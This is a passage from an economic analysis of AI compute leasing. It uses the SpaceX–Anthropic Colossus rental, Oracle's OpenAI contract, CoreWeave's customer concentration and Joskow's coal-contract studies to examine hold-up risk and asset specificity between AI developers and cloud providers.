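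These costs are part of what the developer would lose by leaving. They have little effect on the compute provider's redeployment value as long as another developer already has software for the same chips. Software therefore ties a developer to a chip family. A developer tied to Nvidia's chips can still choose among many providers, but TPUs and Trainium are each available almost entirely through one cloud company, so a developer tied to either is much closer to depending on a single supplier.

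### Rental prices and the commodity claim

If any developer could use the machines, their redeployment value should be close to the market rent. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has the longest record. According to the consultancy BCG, its rent peaked at around $8 an hour in early 2024, fell to $1.96 by late 2025 and rose to $2.64 in April 2026. Using data from the trading platform Ornn, 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September because companies that could not get enough newer chips turned to older ones. At that time, the H200 rented for $4.56 and the newer B200 for $6.75.

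Some people conclude that an hour on a chip such as the H100 is close to a commodity, like a barrel of oil, and that a provider that loses one customer can sell to the next at the going rate. Financial firms are starting to build on this idea. Ornn and Silicon Data publish rental indexes, and futures contracts for chip rental have begun to appear. A provider that sells such a future at $3 an hour would receive $1 for each hour covered if the market fell to $2. The contracts settle in cash because, as BCG points out, transferring chip time between buyer and seller is impractical.

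H100 rental prices are less uniform than those of a commodity such as oil, which also varies in quality but can be shipped to wherever the price is highest. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings by 34 providers was $3.53, or 29% more, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Discounts probably explain some of the gap. BCG adds that each index has its own method, and that similarly priced chips can come with very different networking, storage, support and downtime.

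Scale is a more serious problem for the claim. Published rents mostly reflect deals with customers who want a modest number of chips. A developer that left a gigawatt cluster would put hundreds of thousands of chips on the market at once, and only a few companies could take them all. The market might well have absorbed them in 2026, since BCG reports that only 1% of data-centre space was vacant and that customers had committed to about 92% of new capacity before construction. Finding new customers would have been much harder during the long fall in rents to $1.96.

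Futures protect a provider only against changes in the general rent, so they do not solve this problem. Suppose the market rent stays at $3, but one cluster would fetch only $2 because its layout suits the tenant that has just left. The future pays nothing, and the provider loses $1 because of physical specificity. Someone would have to relet a large cluster to find out how big this loss is in practice.

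### From training to running finished models

A new tenant could use the cluster for inference, which means running a finished model for users, instead of training. Inference also takes large numbers of AI chips, but each copy of the model needs fast connections only among the chips that hold it, often no more than a rack's worth. Separate copies exchange little data, so a company can serve twice as many users by running twice as many copies.

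A training cluster can therefore switch to inference with few physical changes. The tenant loads different software and connects the site to its users, whose distance from the site matters little when an answer takes seconds to produce. Inference makes little use of the costly network between racks. If that network makes up a tenth of the hardware cost, as in the example above, roughly a tenth of the hardware by cost would go mostly unused. Converting an inference cluster to training is harder, since a cluster built for inference may not have such a network.

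Demand from users is also less steady than demand from training, because a training run keeps its chips busy day and night while users mostly arrive during working hours. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic lacked capacity and so made subscribers' usage count more towards their limits during the busiest hours. The same chips would have been less busy at night, although a developer can fill some of those hours with non-urgent work, such as generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

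### Colossus

The clearest case of one developer taking over another's machines began in May 2026, when SpaceX rented Anthropic a large part of two clusters built by xAI, one of Anthropic's direct competitors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built the first cluster, Colossus, in Memphis to train its own model, Grok, and then built a second, Colossus II. SpaceX, also Musk's company, had bought xAI in February.

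According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share offering, Anthropic gets about 325,000 Nvidia chips and pays $1.25bn a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. After an initial three months, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic received all of the original Colossus, with more than 220,000 chips, and planned to use the new capacity mainly for inference.

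SpaceX told investors that it was earning money from unused capacity. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a different explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX could not make the site work for Grok. It had wanted to train one model across Colossus and two other campuses more than ten miles away, but ran into delays on the connection. Distance alone cannot explain the delays, because light crosses ten miles of fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Bloomberg's sources also blamed ageing network equipment.

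The site also had a mixture of chips. 卜 explains in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* that a shared training job runs only as fast as its oldest chips, because the faster ones must wait for them. If half the chips are twice as fast as the rest and all get equal work, the fast half is idle for half of each step. Inference mostly avoids this problem because each copy of the model can run on chips of one kind, so the cluster's worst fault as a training site mattered much less to Anthropic.

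Anthropic does not seem to have received a discount for taking someone else's machines. It pays about $5.27 per chip per hour. The exact mix of chips is uncertain, but an even split of H100s and B200s would have cost about $5.02 at early September's rents, which had risen since the deal. Critics whom 卜 cites thought the price was above the market. According to 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), Google agreed to pay $920m a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, or roughly $11.50 per chip per hour. Newer chips may explain the higher price.

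The business has grown quickly since then. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put Anthropic's payments to SpaceX at about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity in two agreements is running. By late November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026). SpaceX also talked to Microsoft over the summer about leasing it capacity (The Information, *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*). Meta may become another example, as it was reportedly discussing a $10bn data-centre lease with Anthropic in July (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal*, 2026).

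Colossus is strong evidence against high physical specificity in Nvidia clusters. xAI chose the chips, layout and building for its own use, yet Anthropic, a competitor, still paid about the market rate or more. The original site had apparently become worth more to Anthropic than to xAI, whereas a specific asset should be worth most to the user it was built for.

This case is a limited guide to rented clusters. No tenant had left, so SpaceX could choose when to rent out the machines. Anthropic was also desperately short of capacity. Because Anthropic took the site mainly for inference, the deal is little evidence of what a developer would pay to train a frontier model on a rival's old cluster.

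### Whether new generations make old clusters unwanted

The opposite of the commodity view is that frontier developers will always want the newest chips, so an old cluster has no serious second customer. How long chips stay useful is also at issue in a dispute about accounting. 정 recalls that the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies in 2025 of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years to make their profits look higher. Hardware that costs $30bn takes $5bn a year off profits if the owner expects it to last six years, and $10bn if the owner expects three. CoreWeave was using six years in 2025, while Amazon had just cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast.

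Rents in 2026 have supported the longer periods. The H100 was about four years old when its rent jumped in the summer. In late November the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the newer B300 for $10.85, only 14% more, and H100 and H200 rents also rose that week (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)). The gap would have been much larger if the B300 had made the B200 unwanted. But these prices reflect a shortage. The H100 lost about three-quarters of its rent between early 2024 and late 2025, and another such fall could make even five years look optimistic.

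The claim is more accurate for frontier training. SpaceX trains its next model, Grok-5, on Colossus II and gave up the older site. A leading developer that rents an old cluster today will probably use it for inference, smaller models or experiments. Developers need so much capacity for these purposes that the owner still has a customer and, so far, a good rent.

Where electricity is limited, owners could replace old chips that customers still want to rent. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts and one with eight B200s at about 14.3. At early September's rents, each kilowatt earned about $2.57 an hour with H100s and $3.78 with B200s, a difference of roughly $10,500 over a year of continuous use. Epoch AI estimates that new hardware costs about $30,000 per kilowatt, or $7,200 a year at the rate in its model. An owner that could get no more power would therefore gain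 by replacing working H100s with B200s if customers rented either kind more than about two-thirds of the time. This is a rough calculation based on rents for small numbers of chips. The H100s would still have some value at a site with spare power, less the cost of moving them.

Depreciation alone doesn't give any particular developer leverage, because an ageing chip loses value for every customer. But under a long contract at a fixed rent, a developer has an obvious reason to ask for a reduction if market rents fall well below the agreed rent, even though the machines would suit another developer as well as before. The provider's exposure then depends on how easily the developer can get out of paying.

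## Capacity built for one customer and the compute provider's exposure

A compute provider can depend on one developer even if its machines would suit any other developer. The machines may still be dedicated assets, Williamson's category for ordinary equipment that a seller would not have bought without one large customer.

A laundry in a small town might buy twenty standard washing machines after the hospital promises to send its sheets there. If the hospital changed its mind, the laundry could probably find work for one or two of the machines, but it would have to cut its prices a lot to keep all twenty busy.

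A large cluster of ordinary chips has the same weakness. In an invented example, other customers rent 20 gigawatts of identical chips at $10bn a year per gigawatt, and would rent 1% more for every 1% the price fell. If one developer gave up a gigawatt, the price would have to fall to about $9.5bn for the other customers to rent all of it. If the developer gave up 4.5 gigawatts, the price would have to fall to about $8.2bn, or to $6.7bn if the other customers were only half as responsive to price.

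This arithmetic assumes that the developer's demand disappears. If the developer instead moved to another provider, it would take up capacity there, and the customers it displaced would need capacity elsewhere. Unless the new provider had built extra capacity to win the developer, the first provider could probably relet its cluster at close to the old price after some delay. A provider with dedicated assets is therefore more exposed to a customer that shrinks or fails than to one that threatens to switch. But a struggling customer also has leverage, because the provider may prefer a lower rent to getting the whole cluster back.

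### Oracle's contract with OpenAI

The largest known example is Oracle's contract with OpenAI. *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) puts it at $300bn over five years. That averages $60bn a year, nearly as much as Oracle's total revenue of $67.4bn in the year to May 2026.

Oracle took on this role partly because lenders trusted it more than they trusted OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, citing The Information, says that OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own sites but found that it would pay a significant premium to borrow. Lenders offered much better terms if Oracle signed the lease. The two companies then agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts across several American sites and reportedly to share cost overruns and savings. If the $300bn pays for those 4.5 gigawatts, the average is about $13bn a year per gigawatt, somewhat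 more than the $10bn in the illustrative case.

It is harder to establish how much of Oracle's future revenue comes from OpenAI. capefearadvisors points out in *Oracle, Adding It Up* that accounting rules let Oracle report its customers in aggregate without naming them. In June 2025 Oracle disclosed a contract worth more than $30bn a year from fiscal 2028, which starts in June 2027, but did not name the customer. According to Oracle's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), contracted revenue that Oracle had not yet earned rose from $138bn to $638bn in a year, mainly because of "certain significant cloud contracts".

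If the full $300bn were still in that total, OpenAI would account for about 47% of it. By the end of August, customers had committed to $664bn, and the same calculation would give 45%. The true share could be lower if Oracle has already earned part of the money, or higher if OpenAI has signed other contracts.

OpenAI's share of Oracle's current revenue is much smaller. No customer brought in 10% of revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI accounted for less than $6.7bn, which is about a ninth of the contract's yearly average. Oracle therefore depends on OpenAI almost entirely for revenue it expects to earn later and is already spending money to prepare for.

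Oracle's capital spending rose from $21.2bn to $55.7bn in fiscal 2026, well above the $32bn of cash its operations produced. At the end of May it owed about $53bn on leases that had already begun, and had signed another $260bn of leases, almost all for data centres, that had not. It also had $13.3bn of other purchase commitments, mainly for power, and soon afterwards committed another $19bn over five years for cloud equipment. By 31 August the leases yet to begin had grown to $288bn, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*.

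These commitments serve all of Oracle's customers, but in *甲骨文的AI焦虑*, 卜 draws on Bloomberg's figures and attributes their size mainly to the OpenAI contract. Six technology companies had together promised about $850bn for data-centre leases that had not begun, and Oracle had the largest share.

Oracle has not sunk all of this money yet. If OpenAI left before a building opened, Oracle would still owe the rent, but it could stop ordering chips, which are the larger part of the cost. Its exposure on each site therefore rises sharply when the chips arrive. Oracle also says it sometimes accepts worse terms from suppliers and commits to larger purchases because chips are scarce. Both make stopping more expensive.

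Some newer contracts leave Oracle with less at stake. In March 2026 Oracle said that most of its latest growth in contracted revenue came from large AI deals in which customers either paid for the chips in advance or supplied their own. By June the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in such deals came to $75bn, according to Verdict. If one of these customers left, Oracle would have much less of its own money tied up in chips, but it would still need to find another customer for the data centre.

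Oracle posted on 20 November that it had secured all the money to fulfil the OpenAI contract. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle linked this to a sale of debt and shares earlier that month. Oracle also said that the Abilene campus was nearly complete and that Shackelford, its next campus of about a gigawatt, had all its permits and would receive its first racks within weeks. Full funding makes Oracle more likely to deliver, but Oracle will be spending money it can't easily recover, and it does not expect its operations to bring in more than it invests until the second half of fiscal 2028. OpenAI's bargaining position will probably improve as Oracle finishes building, unless other customers want the capacity as much.

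### Leases that outlast the contracts

The leases that Oracle had signed but not begun run for 15 to 19 years. Its customers' commitments are much shorter, and Oracle expects to earn about 80% of its contracted revenue within five years. If a five-year customer contract and a site lease started on the same day, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the rent would fall due after the customer's contract ended, assuming equal yearly payments. On the same assumption, the $260bn of leases will cost about $15bn a year, or nearly half of Oracle's operating cash flow in fiscal 2026.

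Oracle describes this risk unusually frankly in its annual report. It says that the length and pricing of its site leases typically do not match those of its customer contracts, and that if customers do not renew, it may be "unable to re-lease, repurpose or assign such capacity on acceptable terms". Its power contracts may also outlast its customer contracts. If a key customer could not pay, Oracle might have to keep paying for data-centre space it did not need. Some of its customers may be heavily in debt, and credit checks and prepayments cannot entirely remove the risk of non-payment.

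Oracle does not mention OpenAI in these warnings, but Bloomberg concluded that OpenAI was the customer Oracle had in mind, according to 卜. 卜 also notes that most large technology companies list data-centre risks, but rarely in such detail. Companies have a legal incentive to list anything that might go wrong, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a loss is. Oracle reported no significant write-down of its property in fiscal 2026. Still, its concern about reletting is what the theory of dedicated assets would predict.

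The mismatch also has an ordinary commercial explanation. Buildings outlast chips, so Oracle would need to buy new chips after the first contract whoever its customer was, and a long lease gives it somewhere to put them. Whether the leases prove worthwhile depends on the value of buildings with power in the 2030s. If such sites become scarcer, a rent fixed in 2026 could be below the market rate, and Oracle could relet at a profit.

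OpenAI would nevertheless have the most freedom at renewal. It could ask for a lower price without breaking any promise, while Oracle would still owe at least ten years' rent. How large a discount OpenAI could get would depend on whether other large customers also wanted the sites.

### CoreWeave's customers

CoreWeave has at times relied on a single customer even more heavily than Oracle does. In the prospectus for its 2025 share offering, it disclosed that Microsoft provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race* reports that one customer made up 85% of CoreWeave's backlog (contracted revenue still to come) at the start of 2025. By the third quarter, no customer made up more than 35% of it.

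CoreWeave's mix of customers changed quickly because it signed very large new contracts. Its results for that quarter, published through Business Wire, put OpenAI's total commitments at up to $22.4bn and a new deal with Meta at up to $14.2bn, against a total backlog of $55.6bn. OpenAI's figure is 40% of the backlog, which is compatible with the 35% maximum because "up to" may include capacity that OpenAI has not firmly ordered, and CoreWeave had already earned some of the money.

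CoreWeave's backlog reached $104.2bn in the second quarter of 2026, and the company added roughly $25bn of commitments early in the third quarter, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI signed nothing more after 2025, its share of the backlog would have fallen to about a fifth.

A broader customer base makes CoreWeave more likely to survive the loss of one customer, but does less to help it find a new tenant for that customer's cluster. If the cluster rents for $10bn a year and the next tenant would pay $7bn, CoreWeave loses $3bn a year whether the cluster is a tenth of its business or all of it. But a provider that can survive that loss can more easily refuse a customer who threatens to leave unless the rent is cut.

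Customers that look separate may also fail together. Investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider likely to pay their debts, accounted for 60% of CoreWeave's backlog in late 2025. They could probably keep paying through a slump in AI, but they would have less reason to renew their contracts. They are also the companies most able to take over a failed developer's cluster.

### The cost of losing the developer

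In the illustrative case, a developer pays $10bn a year for a cluster and has four years left. Suppose it leaves without paying damages and the provider takes six months to find another tenant, losing $5bn in rent. The new tenant pays $7bn a year, so the provider loses a further $3bn a year for three and a half years, or $10.5bn, bringing the total to $15.5bn. The provider would save only about $220m on electricity while the chips stood idle, assuming the cluster draws a gigawatt and power costs $50 per megawatt-hour.

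The provider would earn an average of about $6.1bn a year from reletting over the four years. It would therefore do better to accept any annual rent above that than to let the developer leave, so the developer could in theory demand a reduction of nearly 40%. The result depends heavily on the price the next tenant would pay.

| Rent from the next tenant, $bn a year | Provider's loss over four years, $bn | Lowest rent worth accepting from the developer, $bn a year |
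|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 26.0 | 3.5 |
| 7.0 | 15.5 | 6.1 |
| 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.4 |
| 10.0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| 11.4 | 0 | 10.0 |

The provider stops depending on the developer only if the next tenant would pay about $11.4bn after a six-month vacancy, or $10bn if it could move in immediately. If the next tenant would pay more than this, the provider would gain by losing the developer, and the developer would worry about keeping its place. Each month of vacancy costs the provider about $830m, so a waiting list can be worth as much to it as a good price.

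The earlier market example suggests which rows of the table are realistic. One gigawatt returned to a 20-gigawatt market would probably rent for more than $9bn, since other customers could absorb it with a small fall in price. A rent near $7bn per gigawatt is more plausible if a developer gives up several gigawatts at once, as OpenAI would if it gave up all the capacity it uses from Oracle. Both examples use invented figures, and actual prices would also depend on the age of the chips.

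### How losses reach site owners and lenders

The developer's rent has to cover what the provider owes to others. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5bn a year to own and run. At that rate, the provider would have earned $40bn over the remaining four years and spent $34bn, leaving a surplus of $6bn. After reletting at $7bn a year, it would earn $24.5bn against roughly the same costs. Of the $15.5bn in lost revenue, $6bn is lost profit, and the other $9.5bn has to come from the provider's other businesses, its shareholders or its creditors.

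The provider would still relet at $7bn, although the rent is less than its full costs, because it must pay most of those costs whether or not it has a tenant.

Creditors lose only if the provider cannot cover the gap. Oracle earned $20.6bn of operating profit in fiscal 2026 and sells software to companies in many industries, so it could probably absorb one such loss over four years. If it had to relet all 4.5 gigawatts, the gap would be about $43bn at the same reletting price, and the price would probably be lower with so much capacity to fill. A specialised provider would have little other income and might miss payments during the first months of vacancy.

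If the provider stopped paying rent, the site owner would have to find another tenant, and the owner's lenders would depend on that tenant. Lenders with a claim on the chips could seize them, but would have to sell or rent them out while the market was absorbing the same capacity. This is one way trouble could spread through the arrangements that *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes, in which one failed element can expose both financial backers and insurers to losses.

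If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would still owe rent to the site owners under its leases, so the owners and their lenders would be protected as long as Oracle could pay. For one of the leases that had not begun, Oracle had also guaranteed up to $3.3bn of the site owner's borrowing.

Oracle's lenders and those who lend to the owners of its sites have partly opposed interests. Peck reports that after Oracle's force majeure notice in New Mexico, its bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar. Peck also suggests that bond investors might take some comfort that large technology companies can back away from data-centre commitments. Backing away would help holders of Oracle's own bonds, since Oracle would keep more cash to repay them, but it would harm lenders to the sites, who rely on Oracle's rent.

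### Replacement tenants in a shortage

The main objection to this account is that computing power is scarce, so a provider that lost its largest customer would quickly find others. Capacity was selling out in 2026, and Oracle said in September that demand for its AI services was still growing faster than supply. In three months it had signed more than $30bn of additional AI contracts and, according to its results, brought 850 megawatts of new capacity into operation.

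SpaceX's deal with Anthropic supports the objection more directly, because Anthropic paid roughly the market rate for existing clusters. A provider that could rent out its cluster again on those terms after a short delay would lose little or nothing, as in the cases near the bottom of the table.

EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* reports that Mark Moerdler of Bernstein thinks large cloud companies face limited near-term contract risk. He thinks specialised providers could be more exposed if supply bottlenecks ease, because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand for leased capacity.

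The strength of the objection depends on why the developer leaves. If OpenAI lost its users to Anthropic and Google, those companies would need more capacity and might want OpenAI's old clusters. Oracle could then recover most of the income it had lost from its largest customer. If OpenAI failed because people and businesses were spending less on AI in general, its rivals would also be cutting back, and the other technology companies with large lease commitments might be trying to sublet at the same time. A shortage of capacity in 2026 therefore gives Oracle little protection against a general fall in AI spending.

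Timing also weakens the objection, because Oracle's largest exposure to OpenAI will come after its leased sites open, when the shortage may have ended. In May 2026, most of the buildings Oracle had agreed to lease were not yet in use, and some leases do not start until fiscal 2029.

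## The developer's exit costs and Joskow's evidence from coal

When compute is scarce, a provider can replace a lost customer more easily, but a developer will find it hard to replace a lost cluster. Joskow described the same danger for power companies that buy coal. He pointed out that dedicated assets, which economists usually discuss from the seller's side, create a matching problem for the buyer. A power plant that gets much of its coal from one mine may be unable to find that much elsewhere at short notice, even if the coal is ordinary, so the mine's owner can hold the plant up by threatening to stop deliveries.

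The danger of hold-up depends on how long the buyer can wait for another supplier. A power plant usually keeps several weeks' worth of coal, which gives it time to look for another mine. Computing power can't be stored, so a developer that loses a cluster immediately has less of it. But a developer with other clusters can move its most urgent work to them, whereas a plant that runs out of coal produces nothing.

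### How Joskow tested the theory

Companies that fear hold-up can sign a long-term contract before either invests. The length of a contract therefore indicates how much dependence the two sides expected. In a 1987 study of 277 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities, Joskow tested the theory's prediction that contracts would be longer when investments were more specific to the relationship.

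According to *Long-term contracts in resource goods trade* (Tang, 1993), Joskow measured site specificity by whether the power plant stood at the mouth of the mine, physical specificity by the region the coal came from, and dedicated assets by the quantity in the contract. All three kinds of specificity were associated with longer contracts.

These measures are rough. Kozhevnikova and Lange, in *Determinants of Contract Duration*, note that western coal also had a smaller spot market (deals lasting under a year). A long western contract could therefore reflect either a specialised boiler or a lack of other sellers. Quantity is ambiguous too. A utility that buys a lot of coal might sign a longer contract simply because the cost of negotiating a detailed one is small compared with the coal's value.

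Another difficulty is that companies choose their investments and contracts together, as Kacker (2016) points out in *Regulation and Contract Design*. A utility that expects a long contract is more willing to build beside the mine, so the contract may explain the investment rather than the other way round. Kacker dealt with this by using a change in clean-air law that utilities had not chosen, and still found wide support for the theory.

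Contract length also shows what companies guarded against, which may differ from what happened to them. Prices are more direct evidence, and Joskow's *Price control in long term contracts* examined the clauses that set them. According to Tang, Joskow found that coal prices roughly quadrupled between 1970 and 1981 and that contract prices followed the market fairly closely. Rigid clauses left prices in contracts of different ages only about 10% to 15% apart on average between 1979 and 1981, so neither side had much to gain from breaking a contract.

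### Later studies of coal contracts

Kozhevnikova and Lange repeated Joskow's exercise with 1,914 contracts signed before 1999. They estimated effects separately for the three large American coal regions.

| Estimated effect on contract length, in years | Appalachia | Interior | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant at the mouth of the mine | +8.5 | +18.4 | +15.6 |
| Signed after the railway reform of 1980 | −3.2 | −4.8 | −6.2 |
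| Each percentage point on the ratio of spot to contract coal | no clear effect | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| One contract supplies all of a plant's contracted coal, compared with almost none | −2.1 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| One contract takes all of a mine's contracted coal, compared with almost none | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The effect of building a plant at the mine is large and agrees with Joskow's result, but the estimate rests on very few contracts. Mine-mouth plants signed fewer than 30 across all three regions, about 1% of the total.

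The fourth row tests Joskow's point about buyers fairly directly. A plant that feared losing a supplier it could not replace should have wanted a longer contract when that supplier provided more of its coal. The estimates do not show this in any region, and in Appalachia such contracts were shorter. The mine's reliance on the plant made no clear difference to contract length. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, had earlier found something similar in 89 contracts from Wyoming. Physical investments lengthened those contracts, as the theory predicts, but the capacity that mines had dedicated to a customer shortened them.

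Yet contracts for larger quantities were longer in all three of Kozhevnikova and Lange's regions. Perhaps the absolute amount matters more than the share. A small plant that buys everything from one mine can find another with a little coal to spare, but a very large plant may not find enough anywhere. Appalachia had the most contracts in the sample, and a plant with many sellers nearby could rely on one and still switch. This would fit Joskow's argument about supplies that a buyer cannot replace quickly, although the study was not designed to separate the effect of amount from that of share.

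Alternatives had a clearer influence. The railway reform let railways set their own prices and routes, which made it cheaper for a plant to buy from a distant mine, and contracts signed afterwards were three to six years shorter. That comparison also captures anything else that changed after 1980. The estimate for spot markets is more specific. If spot purchases in the West rose from 10% to 20% of contract purchases, new contracts would be about three years shorter. (The article's text attributes this effect to Appalachia and the West, while its table of results gives it for the Interior and the West.)

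The general trend fits these estimates. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* puts the average coal contract at around 14 years in the early 1980s and eight in the 1990s. The average depends heavily on which contracts are included, and in Kozhevnikova and Lange's sample it was only 4.4 years. More recently, power companies that sell at market prices have bought two-thirds of their coal on the spot market, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *For Some, Coal Contracts are, “Heads I Win, Tails You Lose”*.

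According to the same source, regulated utilities and public power companies are much more likely to sign long contracts, which suggests a different explanation for Joskow's results. Regulated utilities can usually pass fuel costs on to their customers, so they may care less about being stuck with a bad price. But Kozhevnikova and Lange found no clear link between electricity deregulation and contract length, although only 9% of the contracts they studied came after deregulation.

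Tang found that Japanese steel companies paid more for foreign coking coal in return for security of supply, through contracts that were longer or reserved a larger quantity for them. From the mid-1980s they moved strongly towards shorter contracts, and even the long ones came to do little more than set dates for renegotiation.

AI developers in 2026 were more like the western utilities in Joskow's sample than like a power company that buys coal on the spot market. They could rent a few thousand chips by the hour, but customers had reserved most new data-centre capacity before it was built, so a developer that needed a gigawatt had almost no spot market. If compute follows the pattern in coal, contracts for large clusters will become shorter when large clusters come up for rent more often.

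### What a developer would lose

How fast a developer could replace a large cluster depends mostly on whether someone has one to spare. Building a new one takes years. Work at Abilene began in June 2024, and Oracle described the campus as nearly complete in November 2026. Anthropic avoided that wait by taking over Colossus, but a developer could not count on a similar offer.

A developer may get little warning before it loses its chips. For example, either side can end Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic needed a year to replace the original 325,000 chips, it would be without them for nine months and would save about $11.3bn in rent. If each dollar of rent supports $1.40 of value, as in the illustrative case, Anthropic's net loss would be about $4.5bn. SpaceX could threaten to end the agreement without breaching it, though it would lose the same $11.3bn in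 rent unless it found another tenant. There is no report of SpaceX making such a threat.

The replacement might also cost more. The rental price of an H100 rose 22% in the month to early September 2026, and the same rise on a cluster rented for $10bn a year would add $2.2bn a year. A developer that had to replace a cluster quickly could not wait for prices to fall.

Losing capacity hurts a developer sooner if it is already short of compute. Anthropic was rationing subscribers' usage at busy hours in 2026, so losing a cluster would have forced it to turn away paying users or take chips from training.

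Taking chips from training delays the next model, and the developer may never recover the income from those months. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would earn an extra $1bn a month for the six months until a rival catches up. A three-month delay would cost the developer $3bn, because the rival would still catch up on the same date. The provider's leverage is therefore greatest shortly before a release.

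A developer that leaves may also have to move its software to different chips. Fear of hold-up can discourage it from adapting that software to one provider's machines. Tang sets out the standard model. A buyer invests *d*, which raises the benefit *b* it gets from an input that costs the seller *c* to supply. The two companies do best together if the buyer chooses *d* to maximise *b* − *c* − *d*. If they settle the price only after the buyer has invested and split the gain equally, the buyer receives (*b* − *c*)/2 − *d*. It bears the whole cost of investing but gets half the benefit, so it invests too little.

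For example, suppose a developer could spend $600m tuning its software for one cloud company's own chip, making the cluster worth $1bn more to the developer. The work is worth doing, but if the cloud company can raise the price afterwards and take half the gain, the developer would get only $500m for the $600m it spent, so it will not start. A price agreed in advance removes the problem. So does a chip that many providers rent out, because the developer can take its tuned software elsewhere.

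### Buying from several providers

OpenAI and Anthropic both buy computing power from many companies. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had committed to spend about $300bn with Oracle, $250bn with Microsoft, $38bn with Amazon and up to $22.4bn with CoreWeave. Anthropic was using Amazon's and Google's chips and had agreed to buy $30bn of capacity from Microsoft. In 2026 Anthropic added the SpaceX clusters and made a plan to buy AMD chips.

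Renting from several providers limits the loss that any one of them can threaten. A developer that loses one of four similar clusters can drop its least valuable work and move the rest to the other three. Suppose each cluster rents for $10bn a year, and the developer's four uses for them are worth $20bn, $16bn, $14bn and $11bn a year. Whichever cluster it loses, it gives up the use worth $11bn and saves $10bn in rent, so the net loss is $1bn a year. If it had only one cluster, it would give up the use worth $20bn, and the net loss would be $10bn a year.

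The calculation assumes that any cluster can do any of the work. Anthropic, whose software runs on three chip families, comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. Two providers may also depend on the same building, because one cloud company sometimes rents capacity from another, as Microsoft did from CoreWeave. A developer with contracts at both could then lose capacity from both if that building failed. In a rough parallel from coal, Kozhevnikova and Lange found that plants that could receive coal by more than one form of transport did not sign noticeably shorter contracts, and inferred that the extra routes had not changed the availability of supply.

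The commitments are also unevenly spread. Oracle accounts for about half the total of OpenAI's four commitments, though these run for different lengths of time. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX were due to reach about $37bn a year, and very few other companies could replace a supplier of that size.

Both developers probably spread their purchases mainly because no single provider could deliver enough capacity, not to avoid hold-up. A company guarding against the loss of a supplier would want some spare capacity, and Anthropic had none. Whatever the reason, a developer with several contracts is less exposed to each provider.

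### How far the rent could move

Suppose the relationship in the illustrative case ends with four years left to run, and the developer goes a year without a replacement cluster. It loses $14bn of value and saves $10bn in rent, a net loss of $4bn. It then rents an equivalent cluster for $11bn a year, $1bn more than before, which adds $3bn over the remaining three years. Moving the software costs another $1bn, so leaving would cost the developer $8bn in total.

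The provider would lose $15.5bn, so it would accept as little as $24.5bn over the four years instead of $40bn. The developer would pay as much as $48bn. Hold-up could therefore move the yearly rent to anywhere between about $6.1bn and $12bn.

The developer has the stronger position because the provider would lose nearly twice as much. If they renegotiated and split the $23.5bn range equally, the rent would fall 9%, to about $9.1bn a year. An equal split reduces the total payment by half the $7.5bn difference between their losses, or about $3.75bn.

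An equal split assumes that both sides can hold out equally long. In a dispute that left the cluster idle, the provider would lose about $830m of rent a month and the developer about $330m, net of the rent it saved. The provider would normally be in more of a hurry to settle, although the developer might be if it were about to release a model.

An enforceable take-or-pay contract removes the lower part of the range, because the developer cannot credibly threaten to stop paying.

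### Scarcity without specific assets

One objection is that developers struggle to find another cluster because capacity is scarce, not because the clusters are specialised. If every provider is full, a developer has nowhere to move even if its cluster is identical to all the others.

The economist Bart Nooteboom argued in 1993 that dependence can exist without specific assets and need not be equal on the two sides. OpenAI's early dependence on Microsoft was partly of this kind, because its software could have run on another company's Nvidia chips but its contract restricted where it could go. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and then had the right to be offered new work first. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI promised to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. The agreement also settled Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and other matters,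 so OpenAI did not commit the $250bn solely in exchange for that right.

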